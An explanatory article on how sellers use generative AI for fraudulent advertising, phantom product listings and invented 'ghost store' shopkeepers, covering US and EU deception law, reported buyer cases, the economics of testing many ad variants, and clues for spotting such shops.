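# Generative AI in fraudulent advertising and phantom product listings

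## What makes an advertisement or a listing fraudulent

Fraudulent advertising uses false statements, pictures or promises to persuade people to pay for something. With generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, speech or text from a short instruction, a dishonest seller can show a product without having one to photograph, or a workshop without having one to film. Honest shops use the same software, for instance to place a real lamp in a prettier room, so a generated picture doesn't prove fraud. Under both American and European law, the test is what buyers will believe about the offer and whether it is true.

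### One sale, from picture to parcel

A seller who wants to offer a wool coat for $60, but has no coat, might start by generating a picture of one. The picture can come directly from a model provider, a company such as OpenAI or Google that trains a generative model and offers access to it. It can also come from a generation tool, a product built on such models for a particular job, such as making advertisements, animating a talking presenter or laying out a website. In either case, the company receives a request for a woman in a wool coat on an autumn street, and an honest clothes shop might send an identical request.

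Next the seller needs a shop, which can be an independent website or an account on a marketplace such as Amazon or TikTok Shop. To attract visitors, the seller buys advertisements on a platform such as Facebook, which charges the seller to show them and controls who sees them. A platform is any service that carries advertisements or listings, so a marketplace is also a platform, and it often collects the buyer's payment.

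When someone buys a coat from an independent shop by card, a payment firm processes the transaction and passes the money to the seller. A buyer who feels cheated can later ask their bank to reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. In China, buyers overwhelmingly pay the platform itself by bank debit or mobile wallet, so they generally take disputes to the platform instead of a bank, according to *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026).

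The last step is delivery. Many online sellers use dropshipping, which means they sell goods they do not hold and have a third party ship them. This is lawful if the seller describes the goods truthfully. Our imaginary seller forwards the order to a supplier, perhaps in another country, who posts a coat of some kind. The buyer is often the first person to compare the coat with the picture, and by then the seller has the money.

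According to *Buyer beware*, a notice to shoppers from the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), buyers often cannot reach the seller or get a refund afterward. Some operators take the website down once bad reviews accumulate, then reopen under a new name. Whether anyone other than the seller is liable for the loss is a separate legal question. Buyers also defraud sellers, and Zhang and colleagues document some who claim refunds by sending merchants AI-generated photographs of damage, such as mold on fresh food or a cracked screen.

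### Four deceptions

A sale like this can deceive the buyer in four ways, and one shop may use several at once.

In the crudest form of fraud, the seller takes payment for an item with no intention of sending it, or knowing that there is none to send, and the buyer receives nothing. A parcel lost in transit is not fraud, and neither is an order that an honest shop fails to fill because it went bankrupt.

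In other cases the seller ships an item that is worse than the advertised one in a way that buyers care about, such as acrylic instead of wool. One complainant told the ASA that a hooded jumper, advertised in February 2026 with a picture of chunky knitwear, was not knitwear. An item that does not exist in the form shown is a phantom product, whether the buyer receives nothing or something else.

The seller may also be invented while the goods are real, as when a coat matches its picture but the family tailor who supposedly sells it does not exist. A ghost store is an online shop that invents a local business, its owners or its history to sell goods shipped from elsewhere. The ASA's notice lists typical features, including brand names that contain a British city, closing-down sales with a tragic explanation and AI-generated images of the supposed owner. Ghost stores often misdescribe the goods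 too. If a factory made the coat, "handmade by me" is false about both the seller and the coat.

Finally, a seller may present reviews, testimonials or demonstrations from people who do not exist or who never used the product. A synthetic endorser is an AI-generated person, or an AI-generated copy of a real one, shown using or recommending a product. Sellers can also do this without AI. In a ruling on a hair-styling tool, the ASA noted that pictures beside two customer reviews appeared to show another company's product.

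These distinctions matter because each deception requires different evidence. Delivery records can show that nothing arrived, but proving that an item was worse than advertised requires the item itself. Checking who owns the business may expose an invented seller, and records of actual purchases can help identify an invented customer.

### The legal test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act makes deceptive commercial practices unlawful in the United States. Under the policy statement of the FTC, which enforces the Act, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is "material", meaning likely to affect what they buy or do (FTC, 1983). Nobody has to show that a particular buyer was deceived. The agency judges an advertisement by the net impression it leaves as a whole, including pictures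 and sound. If reasonable consumers could read it in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading, even if only a significant minority of them would read it that way.

The EU's test is similar in structure. Under *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), commonly known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct". The practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to make a decision about the purchase that they would not otherwise have made. The deception must concern a matter listed in the directive, such as the product's existence, main characteristics or price, or the trader's identity.

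The average consumer in EU law is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. Courts can decide how that person would react without a survey. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children, both the FTC and European courts take the viewpoint of an ordinary member of that group. An advertisement with visibly flawed AI-generated pictures can therefore be deceptive if the seller directs it at people who would not see through it, even if most shoppers would.

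The directive also has an annex of practices that are always unfair, so an authority need not examine their effect on the average consumer. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) added false consumer reviews and endorsements to that annex. In the United States, the FTC issued a rule in 2024 that covers reviews and testimonials by someone who does not exist, with AI-generated reviews as its example. The four deceptions fit into the two systems as follows.

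| Deception | EU rules | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing arrives | False information on the existence or availability of the product; advertising at a stated price while hiding good reasons to doubt supply | An offer to sell that is not a bona fide offer |
| Something worse arrives | False information on composition, quantity, origin, method of manufacture or expected results | False claims about purpose, efficacy, safety, cost or quality |
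| The seller is an invention | False information on the trader's identity or qualifications; no address beside a priced offer; a false claim to be closing down | False claims about the seller, where they are likely to affect the buyer's choice |
| The customers are inventions | Posing as a consumer; false reviews or endorsements | Reviews or testimonials by people who do not exist or never used the product |

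Under its policy statement, the FTC takes consumer preferences as given and need not ask whether they are objectively justified. If shoppers would rather buy a coat from a retiring tailor than from a warehouse, a ghost store that falsely claims to be a retiring tailor's shop is telling a material lie, even if the coat is good.

Neither test mentions the tool used to make the picture. British regulators, whose rules are closely related to the EU's, take the same approach. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes*, a 2026 note for advertisers, confirms that the UK advertising code applies however the advertiser created the content. When the ASA ruled in 2026 against an advertisement for a robot puppy, it described the footage as showing "real and/or AI-generated puppies" without specifying which. The ruling depended on what buyers would expect the toy to look like and do, and on the seller's failure to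 produce evidence that it met those expectations. A generated picture can also be harmless, such as one of a giraffe reclining on a sofa, which deceives nobody. Both American and EU rules leave room for exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously.

The closest precedent for generated pictures is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965). The company's commercial appeared to show its shaving cream softening sandpaper, but the "sandpaper" was a sheet of plexiglass with sand stuck to it. An appeals court set aside the FTC's initial order as too broad because it could be read as a ban on every undisclosed simulation in television commercials. The FTC then limited the order to simulated tests presented as actual proof of a claim, and the Supreme Court upheld that version. How a picture was made therefore matters when the seller offers it as evidence. On this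 reasoning, a generated video of a mop soaking up a spill would be deceptive if buyers took it for a filmed test, perhaps even if the mop worked well.

An advertisement can be misleading without being fraudulent, because fraud implies a deliberate lie. EU authorities can order a seller to stop misleading advertising without proving loss, intention or negligence, so a shop that copies a supplier's false description in good faith can still break the rules. The US federal crime of wire fraud, which covers schemes carried out over the internet, requires a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretenses. Until recently, American courts disagreed on whether the scheme also had to aim to cause the victim an economic loss. That question determines whether a ghost store that ships decent goods at a fair price can be guilty of wire fraud.

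The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains how the Supreme Court decided whether a lie can be fraud when the victim loses no money. A painting contractor had won public contracts by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The painting was satisfactory and the agencies lost nothing, but the Court unanimously upheld the convictions because a material lie had induced the state to pay. The Court did not settle how much a lie must matter. Under one test, a lie is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, and a store's invented tailor would probably qualify. Under another, the lie must go to "the very essence of the parties' bargain", and a seller could argue that the buyer bargained for a coat and got one. Justice Sotomayor objected that the Court should not have addressed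 cases in which the buyer receives exactly the promised goods, and Justice Gorsuch warned against turning harmless lies into federal crimes. A ghost store that describes its products accurately is therefore clearly at risk under the rules on misleading advertising, but it is less certain that it commits criminal fraud.

### Hard examples

When a shop shows a real dress on a generated model, buyers want to know the dress's color, its cloth and how it hangs, none of which depends on whether the model exists. But image software may redraw the dress too. If it softens a stiff fabric or takes in the waist, the picture shows a fit that no actual body has produced, and buyers will receive something worse than they saw, even if the shop meant no harm. For this reason, the law firm Osborne Clarke advises caution when generated images stand in for the actual product. RPC's *The Advertising Association’s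 2026 GenAI guide*, a law firm's account of a voluntary British guide, suggests that disclosing the use of a generated model should depend on whether the content could mislead a reasonable consumer or affect a purchase. A silent model in an accurately drawn dress seems not to need disclosure, but a model who says she bought the dress and loves it is a synthetic endorser.

A generated background behind a real photograph is usually harmless. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1963), which heard the Colgate case before it reached the Supreme Court, noted that even the FTC's broad early order exempted mock-ups used purely as background. But buyers do draw conclusions from scenery. They can judge a tent's size from a chair beside it, and a workbench behind a pair of boots suggests that the boots were handmade. The ASA's notice on clothing scams reports a ruling against a handbag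 seller whose text and pictures of British streets implied that the business was based in London when it was not. A case based on scenery alone is weaker. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its staff had not shown that buyers assumed Alaskan natives had made them.

Concept art for a pre-order shows a product that does not exist, but buyers are not misled about that if the seller tells them. They rely instead on the seller's promise that the item will be made, will resemble the drawing and will arrive at about the stated time. Those promises can also be deceptive. The EU directive covers claims about availability and delivery date, and its annex bans inviting purchases at a stated price while concealing reasonable grounds to expect that supply will fall short. In the US, the FTC treats a claim phrased as an opinion as actionable if the speaker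 does not honestly hold that opinion, which would cover "we expect to ship in June" from a seller who does not expect to. Concept art that was honest at first can become deceptive if the seller learns that the factory cannot make the product and keeps taking orders.

A small-print notice that images are illustrative rarely stops a misleading picture from being deceptive. The FTC's policy statement warns that many reasonable people never read the fine print, and that a seller who makes first contact through deception may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. A money-back guarantee is not a defense either. Small print can work for minor qualifications, such as a note that the scarf in the photograph is not included with the coat.

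A disclosure of AI use fails when it has to contradict the image. RPC's *CAP issues guidance on use of AI in ads* summarizes advice from the committee that writes the UK advertising code. The committee advises advertisers to consider whether a notice clarifies the message or contradicts it. Its example of a failure is an AI-generated image that overstates the effect of a cosmetic and relies on a disclosure of AI use to correct the impression. Buyers learn from such a notice how the advertiser made the image, but they need to know whether the cosmetic works. The committee does see a use for a clear statement that an influencer is AI-generated, because buyers might otherwise think the person is real.

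## Products that do not exist or do not match the picture

Many of the phantom products that deceived shoppers in late 2026 were Christmas presents. In the weeks before Black Friday, AI-generated videos for heated robes, themed advent calendars and pet accessories drew millions of views. In *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), the news agency AFP interviewed people who had ordered such products. Some had paid and received nothing, while others had received something that looked little like the video. Buyers in Bangladesh, China and Britain describe the same outcomes. In Singapore, AI-generated videos have also misdescribed real goods without the sellers' knowledge.

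### Orders that never arrived

In early October 2026, Tia Evans paid more than $200 for four heated robes. She told AFP she took the risk because she had seen the advertisement repeatedly on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Soon after she paid, the shop's website went offline. She had no reliable tracking information, and the vendor did not answer her messages. When her bank asked whether she recognized the purchase, she left the case open so she could return to it if the robes never came.

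Another buyer paid $280 for a "smart" Christmas tree. The website vanished after the payment, leaving only a fake invoice as proof of purchase. Other shoppers on Reddit reported invalid tracking numbers and listings that had disappeared. Some also told AFP that their card details had been used for unauthorized purchases on gambling websites.

The case of Michelle Richard, who writes a blog about Disney fashion, is harder to classify. Her robe had not shipped when she spoke to AFP. She received a long email and better tracking only after she reported the order to her credit card company. The seller may have been dishonest and reacted to the threat of a chargeback, or may have been late.

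The advertisers also implied that physical shops, including H&M, stocked the robes. H&M told AFP that customers had been asking for them, that it does not sell them, and that the advertisers had falsely used its name and branding. A familiar chain's name reassures buyers that the robe exists and that they can probably return it.

Fraudsters can use a brand in this way without AI. Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organization, collected TikTok and Instagram advertisements from the four weeks before Christmas 2025 that posed as well-known brands or used their names and pictures without permission. *Watch out for scam Facebook ads for bogus Jo Malone advent calendars*, Ramsey's article for the British consumer group Which?, reports seven active advertisements that offered a £350 calendar for around £30. The calendar is a real product with real photographs that a fraudster can copy.

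AFP mentions advent calendars but doesn't follow up with a buyer. Complaints about them go back years. Weekly View (2022) printed a warning from the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American nonprofit that collects complaints about businesses, which dated the first of these frauds to 2021. In most cases the calendar never came because it had never existed. In another version of the warning, Stanly News & Press' *BBB alerts consumers about social media advent calendar scams*, buyers get a tracking number, but the website is gone by the time they try to reach the merchant. One buyer watched the shipping information keep changing for ten days. This fraud worked without generative AI, since nobody could cheaply generate a convincing product video in 2021. What AI adds to it depends on the seller's other costs.

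The same is true of much non-delivery in Bangladesh, where many people buy from sellers on Facebook and pay in advance. Rahman and Sultana (2026), in *Bonik Somiti*, surveyed 124 people who trade this way or moderate groups that warn about fraud, and interviewed 36. Fifty-two buyers had paid in full and 18 had paid 20 to 50 percent in advance for products they never received. The researchers found participants through their own contacts and buyer-seller groups, so the counts show that the practice is familiar but not how common it is nationally. The survey did not link these losses to AI-generated pictures.

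The evidence linking AI to phantom listings on TikTok Shop comes mainly from the company itself. Nicolas Waldmann, who works on the marketplace's governance, told *Business Insider* in November 2025 that fraudulent sellers use generative AI to invent brands, then take buyers' money and deliver nothing. He called it "organized crime," according to PYMNTS's *TikTok Turns to AI to Drive Away AI-Driven Scams* (2025). EMARKETER's *GenAI fuels new wave of ecommerce fraud on TikTok Shop and beyond*, which covers the same interview, adds that sellers use the generated material to get past the platform's moderators as well as to persuade buyers. Waldmann is well placed to know, but neither article identifies a specific brand, seller or buyer, and a marketplace has an interest in blaming organized criminals.

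### Parcels that disappoint

Maggie McGaugh, a content creator in Dallas, orders AI-advertised goods and opens the parcels on Instagram. She told AFP that most are of very poor quality. She said they are smaller than in the video, with dimmer lights or fabric like a cheap costume, and sometimes the buyer has to assemble them. She buys mainly through Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace, because it refunds customers if nothing arrives. This probably skews her results, since sellers who never ship have little reason to use a marketplace that returns the money. Her parcels are therefore good evidence of poor substitutes but little evidence of how often nothing arrives.

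Bellingcat, a nonprofit that investigates using openly available online evidence, examined several such products in 2025. The best-known example in its *Don't Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online* is a coffee mug apparently carved from amethyst and rose quartz. Sellers offered it on Facebook pages and on Amazon, and buyers then posted photographs of mugs that looked little like it. A cat-shaped stained-glass lamp cost less than $23 on Walmart, Amazon and eBay, but some customers received cheap plastic with airbrushed paint.

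In other listings the text contradicted the picture. An eBay seller showed lifelike animal ornaments that looked three-dimensional but were two-dimensional according to the title. A Reddit user who bought similar ornaments received flat acrylic discs with a picture printed on them. Some mug sellers used phrases such as "crystal-like" or "mineral-inspired". Such wording is a weak legal defense, but it may help the seller in practice, because a buyer who relied on the image has a harder time arguing for a refund when the title was accurate.

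One listing offered a crochet pattern for making a toy Highland cow. The pictures showed several different cows, and the seller admitted in reply to complaints that the images were AI-generated. A buyer may not discover that a pattern is bad until after many hours of work.

The clearest phantom product in the Bangladeshi interviews is a frame of Islamic calligraphy. The buyer ordered it from an image with perfect lighting and a premium look, but the frame that arrived had a completely different finish and material. The seller replied that attractive images draw attention to the page. When the buyer offered to pay more for the exact item shown, the seller admitted that the image was AI-generated and that the business had no artist who could make such calligraphy. Seven interviewed buyers told Rahman and Sultana about deception with AI-generated content, while 38 surveyed buyers reported older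 methods, such as edited photographs, filters, and overlays that hide defects or add a brand's logo.

Buyers care whether a product image is edited or generated, because an edited photograph at least starts from the item for sale. ChinaTechNews' *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026) describes Zhou Ting, a student who waited a month for a pre-ordered dress and received a wrinkled garment with a different hemline. Zhou complained that sellers used to retouch photographs of a real garment but now use AI to invent the details, so buyers can no longer judge the dress from the picture.

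Buyers sometimes receive a decent substitute. Around the beginning of 2024, Assan Sayad paid $40 for a "quilted" bomber jacket with a cloud design and got what looked like a good-quality sweatshirt, according to Fox Business' *Shoppers urged to think before they click*. Another buyer fared worse, telling the BBB that an advent calendar that was supposed to measure about two feet by two and hold branded plush toys turned out to be a box of five inches by seven. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* reports that its researchers ordered from online boutiques that used AI in their promotion, and that every item came from China and none matched its pictures or description.

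### Real goods, false videos

In March 2026 the Singaporean writer Xie Shi Min saw her novel, *Ghost Hunters of Geylang*, recommended on the front page of Shopee, a large Southeast Asian marketplace. The product page played a video in which an AI-generated woman described the book as a lighthearted adventure about children catching ghosts. The novel is a horror story for readers of about 13 to 18 and deals with danger and trauma. The video also showed inside pages and illustrations that are not in the book, dropped letters from the title, and changed the sword on the cover into something else.

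Xie told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that she had not known Shopee would add AI videos to product pages, and that Shopee had not asked her. Her publisher, Epigram Books, reported the video. On August 20 she found a different video in its place, which showed the woman from the cover running barefoot through an unknown street, with garbled subtitles below. That video was gone by the evening of August 25. Lianhe Zaobao's *人工智能宣传视频乱推销小说 作家忧误导读者砸自身招牌* (2026) reports that five or six authors had described similar problems to the publisher.

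*Fake AI ads are ruining the online shopping experience* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, mentions other sellers on Shopee and TikTok Shop who found AI-generated videos of their products, with warped book covers and calendars shown at sizes far from the real ones. A parent who buys Xie's novel for a seven-year-old, like the buyer of the crystal mug, gets something different from what the video advertised. But the book is genuine, and Xie doesn't profit from the deception and risks bad reviews and a reputation for writing with AI.

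TikTok Shop offers sellers a tool, AI Video Maker, that automatically generates shoppable clips. Affiliates, who earn a commission on sales they bring in, also generate clips for products they may never have handled. Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop is filling with AI-generated product videos and avatars* (2026) reports that the appliance maker SharkNinja has banned AI content and withholds commission from affiliates who use it, but that brands have limited power to stop it. A buyer who sees a false AI-generated video therefore cannot tell whether the seller, an affiliate or the marketplace produced it, and a count of such videos would overstate the number of dishonest sellers.

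### How the scheme earns money

A dishonest seller has to pay for advertising before earning anything. The seller starts by generating a short demonstration video showing, for example, a softly glowing robe and a woman sinking into a sofa.

The seller then makes many versions, each with a different opening shot, presenter, color or slogan, and pays the platform to show each to a small audience. Christina Inge, a digital media expert, told AFP that sellers test "hundreds of ad variations to find the audience for the fake". Honest brands use similar methods. Some that sell on TikTok Shop use AI to recreate successful influencer posts, and others publish hundreds of videos a month without paying creators or sending out samples, according to a *Business Insider* investigation cited by YPulse (2026). In a pending lawsuit, one supplement company alleges that a competitor was responsible for hundreds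 of TikTok Shop videos and advertisements with AI-generated "doctors" for a single product range, according to 404 Media.

Most versions fail, and the seller drops them and spends the rest of the money on the one that sells. Much of this is now automatic, and TikTok's advertising system, GMV Max, has begun to distribute more AI-generated material, according to 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了：AI已开始抢走副业生意* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Business Insider* report. The advertisement that followed Evans across three platforms probably had a good deal of money behind it, as the successful versions do. She took its frequency as a reason to trust it.

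Once orders arrive, the seller mails either something cheap or nothing. Long delivery times help the seller in both cases, because a buyer who expects to wait three weeks does not complain in the first week. The shop closes when disputes begin to arrive, or shortly before. A moderator of a Bangladeshi fraud-warning group told Rahman and Sultana about a Facebook page that took advance payments for handbags and did not deliver them. A few months later, the same photographs and captions reappeared with a new page name, administrator and telephone number.

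The seller's profit is

profit = orders × (price − goods and shipping − refunds and chargebacks) − advertising − production

where the amounts in the brackets are averages per order. The following numbers are invented. A seller takes 1,000 orders for a robe at $50. A thin substitute costs $10 to buy and post. One buyer in five gets the full $50 back, which averages $10 per order. That leaves $30 per order, or $30,000 in all. The seller has made 40 versions of the advertisement, spent $50 on a trial of each, and put $20,000 behind the winner, so advertising has cost $22,000. This leaves $8,000 to cover production, and the table changes only what production costs.

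| How the seller gets each version | Cost per version | Cost of 40 versions | Profit | Versions that $10,000 pays for, with trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films a prop with a hired presenter | $200 | $8,000 | $0 | 40 |
| Generates it | $2 | $80 | $7,920 | 192 |
| Generates it more cheaply | $0.10 | $4 | $7,996 | 199 |
| Copies someone else's video | $0 | $0 | $8,000 | 200, if that many exist |

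Switching from filmed to AI-generated video turns a scheme that only breaks even into one that earns almost $8,000. A further twentyfold fall in the price of video adds just $76, so the other terms in the formula now matter much more. The profit disappears if the refund rate rises from 20% to 36%, if advertising costs $30 per order instead of $22, or if the payment firm holds back $8,000 of the $50,000 that buyers paid. A seller in this position would accept higher video costs to keep an advertising account open another week.

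The last column shows why cheaper production leads to more versions. Making and testing 40 filmed versions costs $10,000. Generating the video with AI cuts the cost per version from $250 to $52, including the trial, so the same money pays for 192. If each version independently has a 1 percent chance of selling well, the chance of at least one success among n versions is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 33 percent for 40 versions and 85 percent for 192. The real gain would be smaller because versions of one robe video are not independent, and they all fail if nobody wants the robe. The number of versions also soon stops growing, because each trial still costs $50 however cheap the video becomes.

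Trials can cost less on TikTok Shop, where an affiliate can post a video without paying to promote it. Production may then be the main cost of a version, so cheap generation should matter most there. The limits become the number of accounts that can post and the patience of viewers. Cheap generation also matters more to a shop that stays open for a few weeks than to an established brand, which can spread the cost of one filmed advertisement over many more orders.

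Comparing AI with filming overstates what AI saves, though. Sellers of nonexistent advent calendars in 2021 could take a picture from somewhere else instead of filming anything, and generating a picture saves nothing compared with stealing one. The advantage of AI is that it can show products nobody has photographed, such as a mug carved from amethyst. A generated picture also has no original for a suspicious buyer to find, and a seller can generate another fifty versions when the first ones stop working.

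The formula also explains why a seller who doesn't care about satisfying customers may still post a parcel. In the example, sending nothing saves $10 per order, but it pays only if it raises the share of buyers who recover their $50 by less than 20 percentage points. A parcel gives the seller a real tracking number and makes the dispute about quality, which a bank may find harder to settle. Sellers have less reason to send one where refunds are already rare. Of the Bangladeshi participants, 12 had contacted a bank or payment service and eight had gone to the police, and many said these steps led to no meaningful resolution.

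### Clues in the picture and around it

Bellingcat first looked for errors in the images. On the crystal mug, the lines of the mineral did not meet, a smudge in the middle looked like digital paint, and part of the rim faded away. The Highland cow's nostrils changed shape between pictures, its hair did not look like crochet yarn, and its eyes reflected light differently although they faced the same way. A listing with only one view was also suspicious, because image generators at the time could not reliably draw the same object twice.

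These clues are less reliable now. Newer generators can take a reference picture and redraw the object from another side, so several matching views no longer prove much. The bank Santander made ten AI-generated advertisements for social media and found that three quarters of Britons could not correctly identify a fake, according to Which?'s *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping*. Flaws persist in 2026. Xie's second video had garbled subtitles, and 凤凰网科技 describes robotic voices and products that defy physics, such as pressure washers and pet brushes that finish the job within seconds. These examples show that careless work is still common, but they include only the videos that people caught, so we can't tell from them how many better ones went unnoticed.

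Clues about the object itself are more reliable because they do not depend on how well the software draws. One Etsy listing showed a mug that looked like volcanic rock with glowing red cracks, but it mentioned no battery or cable. Other stained-glass lamps cost at least a hundred dollars, although their plain domes should be easier to make than a cat. A reverse image search can find the same picture under other sellers' names, along with their reviews. Buyers' photographs are even more useful, especially if they show the item in an ordinary home, though a determined seller can generate those too.

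Visual flaws, or the lack of them, are not enough to show whether a listing is fraudulent. The Jo Malone calendar offer could pass every visual test by using the company's own photographs. The best clue was the price of £30 for £350 worth of perfume and candles.

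## Invented shops and shopkeepers

A very low price makes buyers suspicious only if they can't explain it. An 80% discount looks less strange when a widow is clearing out the shop she ran with her husband for 29 years. Since at least November 2024, sellers have invented shopkeepers like her to sell clothes, boots, jewelry and lamps. A supplier, usually in Asia, posts the goods to the buyer.

### Ghost stores and ordinary dropshipping

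Most ghost stores rely on dropshipping, but so do many honest shops. Walsh, who investigated 20 suspect shops for Which? in *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*, later told McKoy, in *The shopping sites that are misleading customers*, that the furniture retailer Wayfair began as a pure dropshipper. A dropshipper can be slow or sell bad shirts without being a ghost store. A shop is a ghost store if it pretends to be a local business, with an invented family, street, decades of trade and often a closing date.

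The clothes Walsh received from four of the shops cost £200 in all, and she found what appeared to be the same items on online marketplaces for less than £40. Some of that gap comes from lies about the goods, such as "linen" shirts that were 95% polyester, so it doesn't show how much the family story alone adds to the price.

When challenged, sellers tend to defend dropshipping. Ivy Luna UK, supposedly named after the mother and daughter who own it, told Walsh that it was a legitimate business and that using a fulfillment partner in China let it offer a wider range at lower prices. This explanation may be true, but it isn't evidence that the mother and daughter exist.

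### Three cap makers and a lamp shop

Denny Svehla, a Neil Diamond tribute artist in Rockford, Illinois, bought caps from a craftsman who was supposedly retiring after more than 50 years. Svehla, who has a small business himself, added a tip. A tracking update then showed the caps coming from mainland China, and their quality disappointed him. *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026), the ABC News investigation that reported his case, identified dozens of similar shops. At least three of them, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, used almost the same pitch, that the owner was retiring after decades and needed to clear his stock.

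Three old hatters with the same retirement story suggest a script. When ABC asked whether George was a real person, a representative of the shop didn't answer, but praised the caps and objected to the idea that foreign goods are automatically inferior.

*George's Caps*, a November 2026 notice from the American nonprofit Truth in Advertising, gave more evidence about George. By then his website presented him as 78 and closing after 38 years, but its domain dated from February 2026. AI-detection tools classified his portrait, the picture of his shop and those of several customers as generated. The lettering in the shop window was garbled. The site gave a Wyoming address but noted that customers could not send returns there, and the refund policy did not give the warehouse's location. Six months after ABC's report, a Meta advertisement still had George asking people to help him empty his shelves.

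The lamp shop that ABC covered was easier to disprove. A boutique named Aluné announced on Facebook that it was leaving New York after two decades, with a picture of a couple laying out lamps on the sidewalk. Its address was on one of the city's most expensive streets, between Chanel and Versace, but reporters who went there found no trace of the company. Experts also judged the advertising to be AI-generated, though the visit is better evidence because it doesn't depend on judging a picture.

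The reporters also found four nearly identical videos selling resin lamps. In each, a different middle-aged man spoke the same script, seemingly in the same garage. A shopper who saw only one of the videos could easily take the man for real, because the trick shows only when the videos are compared.

### Patrick and Eileen

The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses*, published in October 2025, examined two shops that sold to British buyers. One, C'est La Vie, was supposedly a jeweler's in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter that Eileen and Patrick had run for 29 years. Its advertisements said that Patrick had died and that Eileen was closing the shop with 80% off. Customers complained of "lumps of resin" and "plastic junk", and the returns address was in China.

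Mark Lee, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, thought the pictures of the couple were well made but "a little bit too perfect and staged to be real". His judgment by eye would be weak evidence on its own, but the seller's reaction is stronger. Within hours of the BBC first making contact, everything on the site had sold out and a message from Eileen said she was packing the last orders. The seller then renamed the shop "Alice and Fred" for a while before restoring the old name, which a real widow would have no reason to do.

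The other shop, Mabel & Daisy, presented itself as a mother-and-daughter clothing firm in Bristol but had an address in Hong Kong. The BBC wrote only that its pictures appeared to be AI-generated, so the evidence against the shop is mainly its address and buyers' complaints. Justyne Gough paid £40 for a dress that looked nothing like the one on the website. The shop asked for another £20 to return it, and she eventually got £20 back. Another customer, Emma, bought a £50 jacket that was far too big, and the shop offered to send a smaller one for an extra £10. Together, the two shops had more than 500 one-star reviews on Trustpilot.

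Deanna Newman started the real C'est la vie, a jewelry business in Ontario, in 2024. In the summer of 2025, angry strangers began asking her for refunds. According to the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, some also sent condolences on the death of her husband. The Star's *Beware of online ads with elaborate backstories* (2026), an Associated Press story that The Republic also carried, adds that another customer was sorry about her son. Newman had found several C'est La Vie sites with supposed shops in New York, Birmingham and Dublin, and their operators told more than one story of bereavement.

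The couple's names also appeared on Facebook in May 2025, when a Patrick and Eileen Morgan said goodbye to the customers of their Dublin boutique. The Journal's *'Never order off this site'*, an Irish investigation published that August, found that neither the Morgans nor their shop existed. Sellers may be sharing the same story, though Patrick and Eileen are also obvious names to choose for an Irish couple.

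### Checking whether a shop exists

The Journal examined 95 websites that posed as Irish fashion shops, relying largely on records such as Facebook's information on who runs a page and what it was previously called. Of the 91 Facebook pages linked to these shops, 31 had started under another name. Ciara Cork's page, for example, was once called NovaLouise Danmark. The same person paid for advertisements for Collins Kildare, Nolan Kildare, and Kate and Liam Dublin.

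These records also complicate the usual account of Chinese firms posing as local ones, because 36 of the pages had administrators in the Netherlands. A parcel from China shows where the supplier is, but the person running the shop may be somewhere else. The ASA understood from a complainant that one ghost store, Luxelle-London, was in China. However, the shop's terms gave a "Chamber of Commerce Number", and Dutch businesses register with a chamber of commerce, while British companies register with Companies House.

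Each of the usual checks can also raise suspicion about an honest shop, so investigators generally combine several.

| Check | What it turned up | How an honest shop could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the premises | Two "Irish" shops gave addresses that were homes in Dublin (The Journal) | Many small sellers work from home |
| Date the website | Two long-established knitwear shops had domains from the previous November (The Republic) | An old shop can open a new website |
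| Search the company register | Companies House had no record of Avery & Rose, a "family business" of 26 years (Walsh) | A sole trader need not register there |
| See who runs the page | Only one of 91 pages had an administrator in Ireland (The Journal) | A shop can hire an agency abroad |
| Search for the goods | The two knitwear shops showed the same sweaters in the same pictures (The Republic) | Two shops can share a supplier |
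| Run an AI detector | George's portrait came out as generated (Truth in Advertising) | Detectors make mistakes, and a shy owner may prefer a generated portrait |

### Why the story sells

The invented stories present a purchase as a way to help someone. "I'm sitting there thinking I'm trying to help someone," Svehla told ABC. *Consumers warned about ghost stores imitating Australian businesses*, a notice from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), describes the same appeal to people who want to support local shops. *Numerous fraudulent ghost stores on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), from a consumer-protection team at the Austrian Institute for Applied Telecommunications (ÖIAT), lists illness, death and losing out to big corporations as the usual reasons given for closing. Some sellers also present themselves as targets of cruelty from strangers. In one video ABC found,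 the supposed maker answers a comment mocking a 32-year-old man for making Mario lamps in his bedroom.

The story also gives a reason for the low price. Ivy Luna offered Walsh a knitted cardigan at £34.95, down from £99.95. Without an explanation, a 65% cut suggests that something is wrong with the cardigan. If the owners are closing or starting a new chapter, the cut seems to have nothing to do with quality. The claimed long history helps too, because a shop that has lasted 30 years has presumably satisfied its customers.

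The advertisements also often say that the sale ends tonight. Ivy Luna's "revival" sale had a countdown clock that restarted every day for months. The checks in the table are quick, and Walsh needed less than a minute to debunk the claims of Avery & Rose. But someone scrolling on a phone who believes there are two hours left to help a widow is unlikely to think of checking.

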